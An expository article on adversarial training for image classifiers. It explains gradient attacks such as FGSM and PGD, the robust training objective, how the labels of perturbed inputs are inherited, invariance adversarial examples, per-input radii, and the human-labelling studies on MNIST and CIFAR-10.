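# Adversarial training and the labelling of perturbed inputs: why robustness is hard to get from supervised learning

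## Adversarial examples, adversarial training and the label it assumes

Adversarial training makes classifiers harder to fool. A classifier assigns each input one of a fixed set of classes, such as "cat" or "ship" for a photograph, or "spam" or "not spam" for a message. Small, deliberately chosen changes to an input can make an otherwise accurate classifier return the wrong class. Adversarial training generates such changes automatically and teaches the model to return the right class anyway. This requires knowing the right class for the changed input. In the standard version, the training program copies the original input's label, and nobody checks whether it is still correct.

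Developers usually train classifiers by supervised learning, using examples that each pair an input x with a label y, the class that a person or a rule has given it. Research in this field often uses MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes. The model has many adjustable parameters, written θ, and outputs a probability for every class. A loss function L(θ, x, y) turns that output into a penalty. The usual choice is cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the labelled class, so a probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1 and a probability of 0.1 gives a loss of about 2.3. Training repeatedly adjusts the parameters in the direction that lowers the average loss. Afterwards the developer measures clean accuracy, the share of unaltered test inputs that the model classifies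 correctly.

Loss and clean accuracy are both averages over inputs from one distribution. Mądry and Kolter's tutorial slides, *Adversarial Robustness*, list this as a limitation of supervised learning because developers score a model by its fraction of mistakes in testing, while the inputs it receives in use do not follow the distribution of its training data. An adversary is the extreme case because they choose the input. A model could classify 99% of test images correctly but misclassify a nearly identical version of each one, and its average accuracy would not show this.

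Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found that small changes to an image could make a classifier mislabel it, and they coined the term "adversarial example" for such altered inputs. Work on evading spam filters is older, as Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues (2019) point out in *On the Hardness of Robust Classification*. For each image, Szegedy and colleagues picked a wrong class and ran an optimisation routine to look for the smallest perturbation, or change to the input, that would make the network output that class. It succeeded on every sample they tried, in every network they studied, with perturbations that are hard to see. On MNIST, perturbations with a standard deviation of about 0.06, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, brought accuracy to zero, whereas random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable but left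 the network right about half the time. A fair number of the perturbed images also fooled networks with a different design or with entirely separate training data. The method assumes, as the paper states, that imperceptibly tiny perturbations "do not normally change the underlying class".

### How many tiny changes add up

Even a linear classifier can have adversarial examples. Suppose a classifier multiplies each of 100 input numbers by a weight of either +0.1 or −0.1, adds the results, and returns class A if the total is above zero and class B if it is below. If the total for an input is +0.5, the classifier returns A. Suppose every number with a positive weight is then lowered by 0.06, and every number with a negative weight is raised by 0.06. Each change reduces the total by 0.06 × 0.1 = 0.006, so all 100 reduce it by 0.6. The new total is −0.1 and the classifier returns B, although each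 number has changed by only 0.06.

The signs have to be chosen correctly. If a separate coin toss decides whether each number goes up or down, the effects mostly cancel. The average shift is then zero and the typical shift is about 0.06, far below the 0.5 needed to flip the answer.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave the general form. If each input can change by at most ε, and the n weights have an average size of m, the score can shift by as much as ε × m × n, which grows with the number of inputs even when ε is fixed. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers (32 by 32 pixels, three colour values each). With weights of the same size and the same starting score of +0.5, changing each number by 0.002 would flip the answer. That change is about half the smallest brightness step that an ordinary image file can record. Goodfellow and colleagues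 also tested this on a logistic regression, a linear model, that separates handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate was 1.6% on ordinary test digits and 99% when every pixel could change by a quarter of the brightness range. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, presents the same calculation as the cleanest reason to think that adversarial examples are more than numerical accidents.

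The linear example proves that adversarial examples need no exotic cause, but it does not settle what causes them in deep networks. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks are vulnerable because they behave almost linearly around any given input. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this premise by working out where a network's linear pieces begin and end. It found that the path from an image to its adversarial version crosses many of these pieces, and crosses them more densely than paths in random directions do.

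### Two attacks that use the gradient

In the linear example, an attacker can read the damaging changes off the weights. For a deep network, the attacker uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, which lists how fast the loss rises as each input value rises. Ordinary training uses the same kind of calculation, but the attacker keeps the parameters fixed and changes the input instead.

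The defender first chooses a perturbation set, which contains every changed version of an input that the model should handle. The most common choice lets each value move up or down by at most a fixed amount ε, called the radius, independently of the others. For CIFAR-10, the usual radius is 8/255, or eight of the 255 brightness steps in each colour channel.

The single-step attack of Goodfellow and colleagues, the fast gradient sign method, is one line:

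x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

The attacker runs the model on x, computes the loss against the label y, and takes the gradient of the loss with respect to x, keeping only the signs. The attacker then raises each input value with a positive sign by ε and lowers the rest by ε. On the 100-number classifier, this produces the changes described above, and no allowed perturbation raises the loss more. On a deep network, the method may not find the worst perturbation, because the gradient at x may be a poor guide to the loss some distance away. It still gave one MNIST network an error rate of 89.4%.

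Projected gradient descent replaces the one long step with several short ones and looks again after each. It goes like this:

1. Start from a random point in the perturbation set around x.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current point, against the label y.
3. Move every value by a small step in the direction of its sign.
4. Pull any value that has strayed further than ε from the original back to the limit (this is the "projection").
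5. Repeat from step 2 a fixed number of times.

Suppose a colour value is 100, the radius is 8, the step is 2 and the random start is 103. If the gradient stays positive, the value moves to 105, 107 and then 109, which is over the limit, so it is set back to 108. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) used seven such steps when training on CIFAR-10. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) used ten, which is enough to move a value from one end of its allowed range to the other.

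The procedure is not guaranteed to find the worst perturbation in the set. Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, without extreme outliers. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. Their evidence is experimental, and they acknowledge that isolated points with higher loss could exist.

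### The objective and the training loop

Mądry and colleagues put attack and defence into one formula. Ordinary training looks for the parameters that minimise the average loss. Adversarial training looks for the parameters that minimise the average of the worst loss in each perturbation set:

minimise over θ: the average over (x, y) of [ the maximum over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here δ is a perturbation and S is the set of allowed perturbations. The maximum inside the brackets is the attack, which projected gradient descent approximates, and the minimum outside is the training. For each batch of examples, the program attacks the current model, replaces the original inputs with the perturbed ones, and takes an ordinary training step. The worst points move whenever the parameters change, but by Danskin's theorem a step computed at the perturbed points still lowers the worst-case loss if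 the loss is smooth and the search has found a true maximum. Neither condition holds exactly for a neural network, but the adversarial loss still fell steadily in the experiments of Mądry and colleagues.

In an earlier, looser version of the method, Szegedy and colleagues kept a pool of adversarial examples and mixed it into the training data, mainly to improve accuracy on ordinary digits. Goodfellow and colleagues gave equal weight to the loss on the original and the loss on its single-step perturbed version, which reduced their MNIST network's error rate under that attack from 89.4% to 17.9%. Two networks trained on random noise of the same size still had error rates of 86.2% and 90.4%. Mądry and colleagues then found that at larger radii a network trained only on single-step attacks has no resistance to multi-step attacks, and they trained on the multi-step attack throughout. Their CIFAR-10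 model correctly classified 87.3% of clean test images, compared with 95.2% for ordinary training, and 45.8% of images under a 20-step attack. Later work has improved accuracy under attack, with Bartoldson and colleagues reaching 74% against a tougher set of attacks.

Written out as a procedure, the method has five parts:

1. Choose the perturbation set.
2. Generate a perturbed version of each training input by attacking the current model.
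3. Give the perturbed version a label.
4. Retrain on it, and return to part 2 with the updated model.
5. Check the finished model against attacks on test inputs it has not seen.

Part 3 is easy to overlook because the formula leaves the symbol y unchanged. Goodfellow and colleagues acknowledged this when they compared adversarial training to a scheme in which the model requests labels for new points, except that "a heuristic labeler that copies labels from nearby points" replaces the human labeler.

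Adversarial training uses the inherited label y both to find perturbed inputs and to train on them. The attack looks for points where the loss against y is high, and the training step pulls the model's answer at those points back towards y. Both uses are correct if no perturbation in the set changes the true class. But if a perturbation turns a handwritten 3 into a 5, a model that answers "5" is right and still has a high loss against the label "3". The search therefore selects that point, and the training step pushes the model towards the wrong answer. An accurate model is the most exposed to this, because it confidently disagrees with the inherited label at the points where that label is no longer true.

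### Two notions of robust error

To speak of the true label of a perturbed input, one needs something that fixes it. The usual name for this is the oracle, and depending on the task it may be human judgement, a rule or a calculation. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, also let the oracle return "garbage" for an input that nobody could sensibly label. Write c(x) for the oracle's label, f(x) for the model's answer, and "ball" for the set of points within the radius of x. Gourdeau and colleagues distinguish two things that researchers mean by a robust error:

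- Constant-in-the-ball: the model errs on x if the ball contains any point z with f(z) ≠ c(x). To avoid the error, the model must give the original label everywhere in the ball.
- Exact-in-the-ball: the model errs on x if the ball contains any point z with f(z) ≠ c(z). To avoid the error, the model must agree with the oracle at every point of the ball.

*Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2018) calls the constant version "corrupted instance" and the exact version "error region". *Revisiting Adversarial Risk* (2018) uses a narrower definition, in which a perturbation is adversarial only if it changes the model's answer but not the answer of a reference classifier that stands in for the truth.

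The two notions give different results near a class boundary. Suppose each input is a single number, and the oracle labels it "high" if it is at least 0.50 and "low" otherwise. The point 0.48 has the label "low", and a ball of radius 0.05 around it runs from 0.43 to 0.53. A model that follows the oracle's rule outputs "high" at 0.51. This is an error in the constant sense, because the original label was "low", but not in the exact sense, because the oracle also labels 0.51 "high". A second model with its cut-off at 0.54 outputs "low" throughout the ball, so it makes no error in the constant sense, but in the exact sense it is wrong from 0.50 to 0.53.

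If a second data point at 0.52 has the label "high", its ball overlaps the first point's ball, so no model can keep both original labels throughout. The perfect model now errs on both points in the constant-in-the-ball sense. A model that always answers "low" errs on only one of them, so it gets the better score. The thesis *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023) proves the same result for parity functions, where the label depends on whether the number of ones among certain bits is odd or even. If the adversary may flip a single bit, the true function has a constant-in-the-ball error of 100%, while a constant answer has an error of 50% under uniformly random inputs.

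The constant notion can also understate a bad model's error. Suppose the true answer is "yes" exactly when five particular switches are on, but a model has learned to require those five and 35 others. Suppose also that the switch settings are random and an adversary may flip up to six switches. By the formulas of Diochnos and colleagues, the constant-in-the-ball error is about 3%, since the model answers "no" to nearly everything and six flips seldom change that. The exact-in-the-ball error is 100%, because six flips are enough to get from any setting to one where the true answer is "yes" and the model still answers "no".

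Gourdeau et al. and Diochnos et al. both prefer the exact notion, and they seem to be right about the meaning of "mistake". In practice, people mostly use the constant-in-the-ball notion because checking for an error requires only the model, the input and the input's own label, and an ordinary labelled dataset supplies the last two. Checking for an exact-in-the-ball error requires the oracle's label at every perturbed point, which the dataset lacks. *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) calls the exact version "typically not measurable" for this reason and adopts the constant one. Even the constant version is only partly computable in practice, since a ball in a space of real numbers holds infinitely many points. An attack can prove that an error exists by finding one, but a failed attack does little to show that there are none.

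More examples of the same kind do not determine the labels of perturbed inputs. Gourdeau and colleagues show this with data in which two switches always have the same setting. The true label might be the setting of the first switch or of the second, and every labelled example fits both rules. The rules disagree when only one switch is flipped. Any answer a model gives at such a point is wrong under one of the rules, so its exact-in-the-ball error is at least 50% for at least one of them, however large the dataset. The learner therefore needs information about the perturbed points themselves. In a later paper, *When are Local Queries Useful for Robust Learning?* (2022), Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues supply it through an oracle that checks the model against the truth in the neighbourhood of a training point and returns a counterexample if they differ. With no assumptions about how the data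 are distributed, robust learning becomes possible when that neighbourhood is as large as the adversary's radius, but it remains impossible for a wide variety of problems when the neighbourhood is any smaller.

A dataset's own labels are enough if the oracle's label never changes inside the ball. Then c(z) = c(x) at every point z in the ball, and the two notions are the same. Diochnos and colleagues call this condition "truth proximity", and Tramèr and colleagues describe it as the assumption behind the usual definition of an adversarial example. Whether it holds depends on the task and the perturbation set, and human labellers have found it false for some perturbed images at radii in common use.

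## Choosing which changes should leave the label alone

Before any attack can run, the defender has to decide which changes the model should ignore. Perturbed inputs inherit the labels of the originals, and those labels stay correct only if none of the changes alters the true class. Defenders usually define the perturbation set in one of four ways: a fixed radius, a separate radius for each example, a list of harmless transformations, or a learned distance that approximates human judgement.

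Changes of the same size can affect a picture very differently. In *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality*, Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues (2025) alter a photograph of a rose hip in four ways, each with a largest pixel change of 240/255. The picture still shows a rose hip after noise, motion blur or a change in colour saturation, but the fourth change turns it into a picture of another class. They also explain why one fixed radius for all images is appealing. A program can measure the size of a change without knowing anything about the task, and can pull an oversized change back to the limit with little computation, as projected gradient descent must do at every step. A shared radius also lets researchers compare results.

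Inputs also differ in how much they can change before their correct label does. For this reason, *Consistent Non-Parametric Methods for Maximizing Robustness* (2021) argues against using a single radius for all inputs. Where two classes nearly touch, a large radius is incompatible with accuracy, but a radius small enough for those places gives inputs far from any boundary less protection than they could have.

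Whether a change preserves the label doesn't always depend on its size. A 7 rotated by ten degrees is still a 7, but the rotation switches many pixels between black and white, so a set defined by a small pixel radius would exclude it. A defender can add small rotations and shifts to the set of allowed changes, but has to know which ones preserve the label (a 6 turned far enough is a 9) and can include only those they have thought of. Muthukumar and colleagues cite evidence that models trained on particular kinds of image corruption can overfit to those kinds.

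A learned perceptual distance is a neural network that estimates how different two images look to people. One of the best, DreamSim, was trained on a large collection of human similarity judgements. It can rate a blurred rose hip as close to the original and a different fruit as far away, which no fixed radius in pixel space does reliably. However, because it is a neural network, attackers can fool it too. Bringing a perturbed image back within the allowed distance of the original is also slow and only approximate, and for some tasks even experts would struggle to supply the similarity judgements.

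### The smallest class-changing perturbation

Tramèr and colleagues define, for each input x, how far away the nearest input of another class lies:

ε*(x) = the minimum of ‖Δ‖ over all Δ for which c(x + Δ) is a class other than c(x)

Here ‖Δ‖ is the size of the perturbation under the chosen distance, and c is the oracle. Inputs that the oracle labels as garbage do not count as another class. In the earlier number-line example, where the class boundary is at 0.50, ε* is 0.02 for the point 0.48 and 0.20 for the point 0.30. A common radius of 0.05 is therefore too large for 0.48 and only a quarter of ε* for 0.30.

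If the radius exceeds ε*(x), the set contains label-changing perturbations. When a perturbation changes the oracle's class but a previously correct model keeps its old answer, the result is an invariance adversarial example. This is the reverse of an ordinary adversarial example, where the model's answer changes but the true class does not. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the difference with a classifier that answers "3" to every input. No perturbation can change its answer, but it misclassifies any 3 that someone redraws as another digit.

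Choosing the right radius would avoid both failures only if the distance agreed with the oracle. Tramèr and colleagues call a distance aligned if, for every input x, all inputs with the same label as x are closer to x than all inputs with a different label. Ordinary distance is not aligned even on the number line. The point 0.51 is close to 0.48 but has a different label, while 0.10 is farther away and has the same label. With a radius of 0.01 around 0.48, the model can still answer "high" at 0.10, so it may be too sensitive. A radius of 0.40 covers 0.10 but also requires the answer "low" at 0.51, which makes the model too invariant. A radius of 0.10 allows both failures because it covers 0.51 but not the point 0.10.

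If the radius is too large, a model that fully meets the training objective must misclassify some inputs. If the radius is too small, the model may still classify points beyond it correctly, because ordinary learning generalises, but the objective doesn't require it to.

One defect can also produce both failures. Jacobsen and colleagues built a task whose two classes are concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.3. Their classifier measures an input's distance from the centre but ignores 10 of the 500 coordinates. It is nearly perfect on ordinary test points. An attacker can shift some of the length of a point on the outer sphere into the ignored coordinates, which keeps the point on the outer sphere but makes the classifier label it "inner". The attacker can also move a point from the inner sphere to the outer one by adding length in the ignored coordinates, and the classifier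 will still label it "inner". A test that checks only for changed predictions would detect the first failure but miss the second.

### A perfect distance would amount to a perfect classifier

Tramèr and colleagues prove that building an aligned distance is as hard as solving the classification task perfectly. Their proof uses sequences of ever closer inputs, but its core follows directly from the definition.

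Suppose somebody has an aligned distance for handwritten digits and one correctly labelled example of each digit. For a new image of a 4, alignment guarantees that the closest example is the 4, because it is the only one with the same label. A program that returns the label of the nearest example therefore returns "4". The same reasoning works for every input that has a class, so the distance and the ten labelled images together make a perfect classifier.

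Conversely, a perfect classifier defines an aligned distance, which is 0 between two inputs it puts in the same class and 1 between inputs it puts in different classes. This distance would not save a defender any work. The ball of radius 0.5 around an image of a 4 would contain every possible 4, so constructing it would require already having labelled every input as a 4 or not.

Adversarial training does not need an aligned distance, so the lemma limits it less than it might seem to. Alignment requires every possible 4, however faint, slanted or off-centre, to be closer to a given 4 than any 9 is. A defender who only wants correct labels needs a radius below ε*(x) for each training input, and an ordinary distance is good enough for that. On the number line, for example, a radius of 0.01 keeps the inherited label of 0.48 correct even though the distance is misaligned. However, larger harmless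 changes stay outside the set. The lemma also does not give a value for ε*, so it cannot show that any particular radius in use is too large. People have to look at the pictures to establish that for images.

### Handwritten digits that changed class

Tramèr and colleagues ran such a test on MNIST, chosen because it was the only image dataset on which models had become robust at sizeable radii. For each test digit, their program took training digits of other classes, rotated them by up to 20 degrees, shifted them by up to 6 of the image's 28 pixels, sheared and resized them, and chose one as a target. It then moved each pixel of the test digit towards the target by at most 0.3 or 0.4, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. A separate attack limited the number of changed pixels instead of the size of each change. Neither attack used a classifier, so the same images could test many models.

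The program made 100 images for each attack. One of the researchers also altered 50 test digits by hand in a pixel editor, under the same limits. Forty people classified 100 digits each, half of them unaltered. An attack on an image succeeded if at least 70% of the people agreed on a label different from the original. People had little trouble with the task itself, since all of them gave the same label to 98 of the 100 unaltered digits.

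At radius 0.4, the automated attack changed the human label of 37% of images, and the hand-made changes altered the label of 88%. At 0.3, the figures were 21% and 26%. The large gap at 0.4 means the automated attack misses many class changes possible within that radius, so its success rate is a lower bound on the share of digits whose class can be changed. The attack that limits the number of changed pixels succeeded on 55% of images, changing an average of about 26 of the 784 pixels.

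Some of the automated figures may slightly overstate how many images met the 70% rule. In the earlier version of the study, Jacobsen and colleagues also list 55% and 21%, but they say in the text that only 48 and 14 images met the rule. The 48 images, the 34 that kept their label and the 18 without a consensus add up to 100. The higher figures probably include images on which a new label got the most votes but did not meet the rule, and the 37% may include such images too. The 88% does not, because Tramèr and colleagues state the rule alongside it.

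They then ran models on the images whose human label had changed. At radius 0.3, an undefended network's predictions matched the new label on 33% of them, while a network adversarially trained at that radius matched it on none. The group has only about 21 images, and in the earlier version the undefended network also matched on none, so this gap depends on the choice of undefended network. At 0.4, the undefended network matched on 51%, and the two models designed for robustness to this kind of change matched on 16% and 8%.

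One model's developers had proved that, for 87% of MNIST test images, no change of up to 0.4 per pixel could move its answer away from the test label. On the 100 automated images at that radius, the model returned the original label 96% of the time, roughly as the proof would suggest. It agreed with the people on only 63% of those images (the paper's introduction gives 60%) and on 12% of the hand-made ones. A model that always repeated the original label would get the same scores, since people had changed 37% of the labels in the first group and 88% in the second. The proof was correct, but the labels it kept in place were wrong for many of the images.

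Radius 0.4 is extreme, and results on MNIST may not carry over to photographs. For colour images, Tramèr and colleagues rely on other groups' findings that changes of 25/255 can reliably fool people on CIFAR-10 and that a change of 16/255 can make a cat look like a shower curtain. Both are well above the usual radius of 8/255, although people have also rejected some CIFAR-10 test images that attacks altered within that radius.

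### How a model can be too invariant and still score well

A model can ignore meaningful changes and still do well on ordinary tests, as Jacobsen and colleagues show with a simple example. Suppose a classifier first turns every pixel brighter than 0.5 white and every other pixel black. MNIST pixels are mostly close to 0 or 1, so this hardly affects its accuracy, and it makes the model very robust to changes smaller than about 0.5. But someone can add grey strokes of brightness 0.4 that turn a 1 into a 4 for any human reader. The first step deletes the strokes, and the model classifies the image as a 1 with full confidence. Clean accuracy doesn't reveal this error because ordinary test digits contain no such strokes.

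Tramèr and colleagues put the same idea into a small mathematical model. One feature fixes the true class, with a value of +0.5 for class A and −0.5 for class B. A second feature is either +1 or −1 and in general has almost no connection with the class. Collecting and tidying a dataset removes unusual cases, which can strengthen accidental connections. Suppose that in the tidied data the second feature matches the class 99% of the time. A classifier that uses only the sign of this feature scores 99%, and keeps that score against an attacker who can change every feature by up to 0.99, because no such change flips the sign of +1 or −1. But changing the first feature by slightly more than 0.5 is enough to alter the true class. The attacker can therefore always find a point where the classifier's label differs from the oracle's, while robust accuracy with inherited labels stays at 99%.

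MNIST appears to contain features of this kind. Tramèr and colleagues mention the number of pixels brighter than one half, which should have little to do with whether a digit is an 8 but predicts this fairly well in the dataset, even after changes of 0.4 per pixel. More generally, a model can fit its training data at an excessive radius as long as the perturbation regions around training images of different classes don't overlap. MNIST makes this easy because its digits are centred, upright and almost black and white, and because it lacks the ambiguous images between classes that people can recognise.

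A conservative radius does not entirely prevent the problem. Tramèr and colleagues trained networks at radii from 0 to 0.4 and found that agreement with people on the altered digits fell as the training radius rose. Even networks trained at radii below 0.1 did worse than an undefended one. A network trained at 0.2 was more vulnerable than an undefended one to class changes of size 0.3 and above, although it was never trained to ignore changes that large. The inherited labels are probably nearly all correct at the radii below 0.1, though nobody measured this. If they are, some excess invariance would remain even with perfect labels.

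Adding known harmless transformations helped somewhat. When the attacker in training rotated and shifted each digit before changing its pixels, the resulting networks' labels matched people's more often. A model that must classify shifted digits cannot rely as much on accidents of how the dataset was prepared. Networks trained this way at large radii still did worse than an undefended network.

### What the distance between classes can show

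The main reply to these worries is that standard radii are much smaller than the gaps between classes. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured the distance from each training image to the nearest training image with a different label, defining distance as the largest difference in any one pixel value. The smallest distance was 0.212 on CIFAR-10, about seven times the usual radius of 0.031 (8/255). On MNIST it was 0.737, against a radius that they give as 0.1. Other datasets had a few exceptions, such as duplicate images with different labels, which they set aside.

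Yang and colleagues also prove that a classifier can be both accurate and robust on data with such a gap. Suppose any two points from different classes are at least 2r apart, and a classifier gives each input the class of the nearest point. If a cat image is moved by less than r, it is still within r of a cat, and it must be more than r from every dog, because otherwise the cat and the dog would have been less than 2r apart. The classifier therefore still labels it "cat". They conclude that any conflict between accuracy and robustness on standard datasets comes from training methods and is not inherent, which bears on the loss of clean accuracy discussed later.

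In the CIFAR-10 training data, images of different classes are at least 0.212 apart, and the usual ball radius is 0.031. Balls around images of different classes therefore do not overlap as they did in the earlier number-line example, so a model can in principle match every inherited label at once.

We cannot tell from the distance between data points whether those labels are right. Many images that the dataset does not contain lie between a 3 and a 5 that it does, and the oracle's boundary might run halfway between the two digits or very close to the 3. MNIST shows that a wide gap does not guarantee correct labels. At radius 0.3, two balls together take up 0.6, which is less than the gap of 0.737, but people gave a new label to some of the digits altered at that radius. The classifier in the proof would return the original label for all of them. Its constant-in-the-ball error is zero, but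 the proof does not establish its exact-in-the-ball error.

Yang and colleagues acknowledge part of this. Their theorem is about whole distributions, but their measurements come from samples, so they claim only that images close to another class are rare enough not to appear in the test sets. That is reasonable for predicting accuracy on those test sets, but less reassuring about attacks, which search for unusual points however rare they are.

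The choice of distance makes the gap even less informative. Two images are far apart under this measure if a single pixel differs a lot, so images of the same class can be far apart too. *Adversarial Feature Alignment* (2024) notes that the separation test checks whether an image of another class lies nearby but not whether images of the same class lie close together, so a sample may be nearer to another class than to its own. Later work has still relied on the measured gap. *Utilizing Class Separation Distance for the Evaluation of Corruption Robustness* (2022) uses class separation to evaluate robustness, and *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness* (2024) cites the finding to support a theory that assumes radii far smaller than the distance between classes.

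### Setting a radius for each input

If ε*(x) differs between inputs, the obvious remedy is to estimate it for each one. In *Instance adaptive adversarial training*, Balaji, Goldstein and Hoffman (2019) claim that the usual radius is too large for some CIFAR-10 images. They show an image of a bird that can be made to look like a deer by a perturbation within the radius of 8/255. This is compatible with the measurements of Yang and colleagues, because the deer-like images are not in the training set.

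Their method adjusts the radii during training:

1. Train with one common radius for a short warm-up, usually ten passes through the CIFAR data.
2. Attack each image at slightly more than its current radius. If the model still gives the right class, increase the radius.
3. If the attack succeeds, try again at the current radius. Keep that radius if the model withstands the attack, and otherwise reduce it.
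4. Smooth the change, so that a single result does not move the radius too far.

On CIFAR-10, a mid-sized network's clean accuracy rose from 83.2% to 87.3%, while its accuracy under the strongest attack fell from 42.4% to 41.2%. A larger network improved on both. The trade-off was less favourable on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, where one network's clean accuracy rose from 51.0% to 62.7% but its accuracy against changes of 16/255 fell from 35.8% to 22.7%. By comparison, adjusting one common radius achieves little. *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020) reported robust accuracy of 51.65% and 51.81% for CIFAR-10 models trained at 1.1 and 1.2 times the usual radius.

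Each image's radius should end where another class begins, but the program ends it where the model's prediction changes, which is the same place only if the model is already right. A small radius may mean that an image of a bird really is close to one of a deer, or only that the model classifies images similar to that bird poorly. In the second case, the program cuts back the training that would have helped. If the prediction stays the same after a change that people would notice, the radius can grow past the true boundary. Balaji and colleagues report that images with small radii often look ambiguous and that images with large radii do not. This is encouraging, but their evidence is a selection of pictures, with no count of human judgements.

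Other versions of the idea also depend on the model. *Improving Adversarial Training using Vulnerability-Aware Perturbation Budget* (2024) uses the model's output scores to estimate how close each example lies to the decision boundary. *Adaptive Certified Training* (2023) uses the largest radius at which it can prove that the model's answer stays correct, up to a limit meant to reflect human perception. That limit adds some information from outside the model, but it is the same for every input. *On the (Un-)Avoidability of Adversarial Examples* (2021) states the goal more exactly: a model should keep its answer constant around a point as far as an ideal predictor does. The paper acknowledges that this distance is not straightforward to determine from a data sample.

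Muthukumar and colleagues use labelled data instead of the model's mistakes, and they let the limit depend on direction as well as on the input. For an image x, their program takes 50 representative training images from each other class and asks how far a perturbation δ moves x towards each of them:

d(x, δ) = the maximum over those images z of [ (the distance δ moves x towards z) / (½ × the distance from x to z) ]

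Suppose a deer image is 10 units from a bird image. A change that moves the bird image 3 units straight towards the deer image scores 3/5, or 0.6, and a change of 5 units in the same direction scores 1, the usual limit. A change of 3 units at right angles to that direction scores 0 relative to this deer. Blur and noise can be large without scoring highly because they mostly do not move the image towards another class.

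The ideal form of this distance divides by how far an image can move in each direction before its true class changes. Muthukumar and colleagues prove that no change within the limit alters the true class under this version, but computing it requires knowing the class regions, which again requires the oracle. The practical version instead divides by half the distance to a data point from another class. Dividing by the full distance would admit images that already belong to the other class, and halving it is a guess about where the boundary lies between the two points.

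In their test on ImageNet, they applied 150 combinations of corruption type and severity to 5,000 images, and used the differences between images of different classes as unsafe changes. With either their distance or DreamSim, a threshold could exclude the unsafe changes and still admit most of the corruptions. No limit on the largest pixel change could do this. The test is fairly easy in one respect, because each unsafe change replaces one whole photograph with another. A small edit that barely crosses a class boundary would be harder to catch, and adversarial training tends to find edits of that kind.

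### Training on label-changing perturbations

A more direct approach is to train the model on some invariance examples with their new labels. Rauter, Nocker and colleagues (2023) tried this on MNIST in *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples*. They generated 500 such images with Tramèr and colleagues' program, asked ten people to label them, and used the most common answer for each. For comparison, they trained on 500 images with the program's label, which they describe as the label of the starting input.

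They added this training to an ordinary network and to an adversarially trained one. In a further run, they trained the ordinary network on both kinds of adversarial example at once. The table gives the percentage correct on ordinary test digits, on 100 adversarial examples of radius 0.3, and on 100 hand-made invariance examples from Tramèr and colleagues, scored against human labels.

| Training | Clean | Adversarial | Invariance |
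|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.9 | 0.0 | 80.0 |
| Adversarial | 96.2 | 88.9 | 57.9 |
| Ordinary, then invariance examples with program labels | 7.9 | 7.8 | 25.9 |
| Adversarial, then invariance examples with program labels | 92.0 | 17.4 | 28.0 |
| Ordinary, then invariance examples with human labels | 95.0 | 0.0 | 77.9 |
| Adversarial, then invariance examples with human labels | 99.0 | 52.1 | 67.0 |
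| Both kinds together, with human labels | 96.0 | 79.0 | 71.0 |

Adversarial training lowered accuracy on the invariance examples from 80.0% to 57.9%, in line with the earlier study. Retraining the adversarially trained network with human labels raised this accuracy to 67.0% but removed much of the network's protection against ordinary adversarial examples. Training on both kinds of example gave the best balance, though the adversarially trained network still did better on ordinary adversarial examples and the normally trained network still did better on invariance examples.

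Training with the program's labels gave much worse results than training with human ones. The labels may not account for the whole difference, since clean accuracy fell to 7.9%, below the 10% or so expected from blind guessing, and 500 wrong labels can hardly explain that without some instability in training. Even with correct human labels, the ordinary network's accuracy on invariance examples fell from 80.0% to 77.9%. The experiment is small, with 500 new images added to 60,000 ordinary ones, and the scores fluctuated during training. Rauter and colleagues saw 87% and 76% at one point in the combined run, but using these same test scores to choose when to stop would make the method look better than it is. They tested only MNIST, where ten people can easily label 500 digits, whereas an attack that follows the model produces new images to label at every step.

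## Copying the original label onto the perturbed input

The accuracy of the copied label depends on the model under attack as well as on the radius. An ordinary network relies partly on weak cues that people ignore, so an attack can change its prediction without changing the features a person would use to classify the input. Adversarial training reduces the network's reliance on those cues. Later attacks have to alter the features that define the class, so the copied label becomes less reliable as the training succeeds.

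### Which features an attack has to change

In *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds*, Addepalli, Jain and colleagues (2022) explain this with a small mathematical model from Tsipras and colleagues. The true class y is either +1 or −1. One strong feature equals y with probability p and −y otherwise. The model also has many weak features, each a random number with mean αy and standard deviation 1, where α is small.

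Suppose p is 0.9, α is 0.03 and there are 10,000 weak features. One weak feature is nearly useless, because its noise is over thirty times its average. But the mean of all 10,000 has a standard deviation of only 0.01, so its sign matches the true class about 99.9% of the time. Ordinary training therefore produces a classifier that relies more on the weak features than on the strong one, which is right only 90% of the time.

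An attacker who can change every feature by 0.06 can move the mean of the weak features from +0.03 to −0.03. This lowers the classifier's accuracy from about 99.9% to about 0.1%, although the strong feature has not changed. Tsipras and colleagues proved that any classifier that is 99% accurate on clean inputs is at most 9% accurate under such an attack. If people judge the class by the strong feature, as Addepalli and colleagues assume, the attack does not change any input's class.

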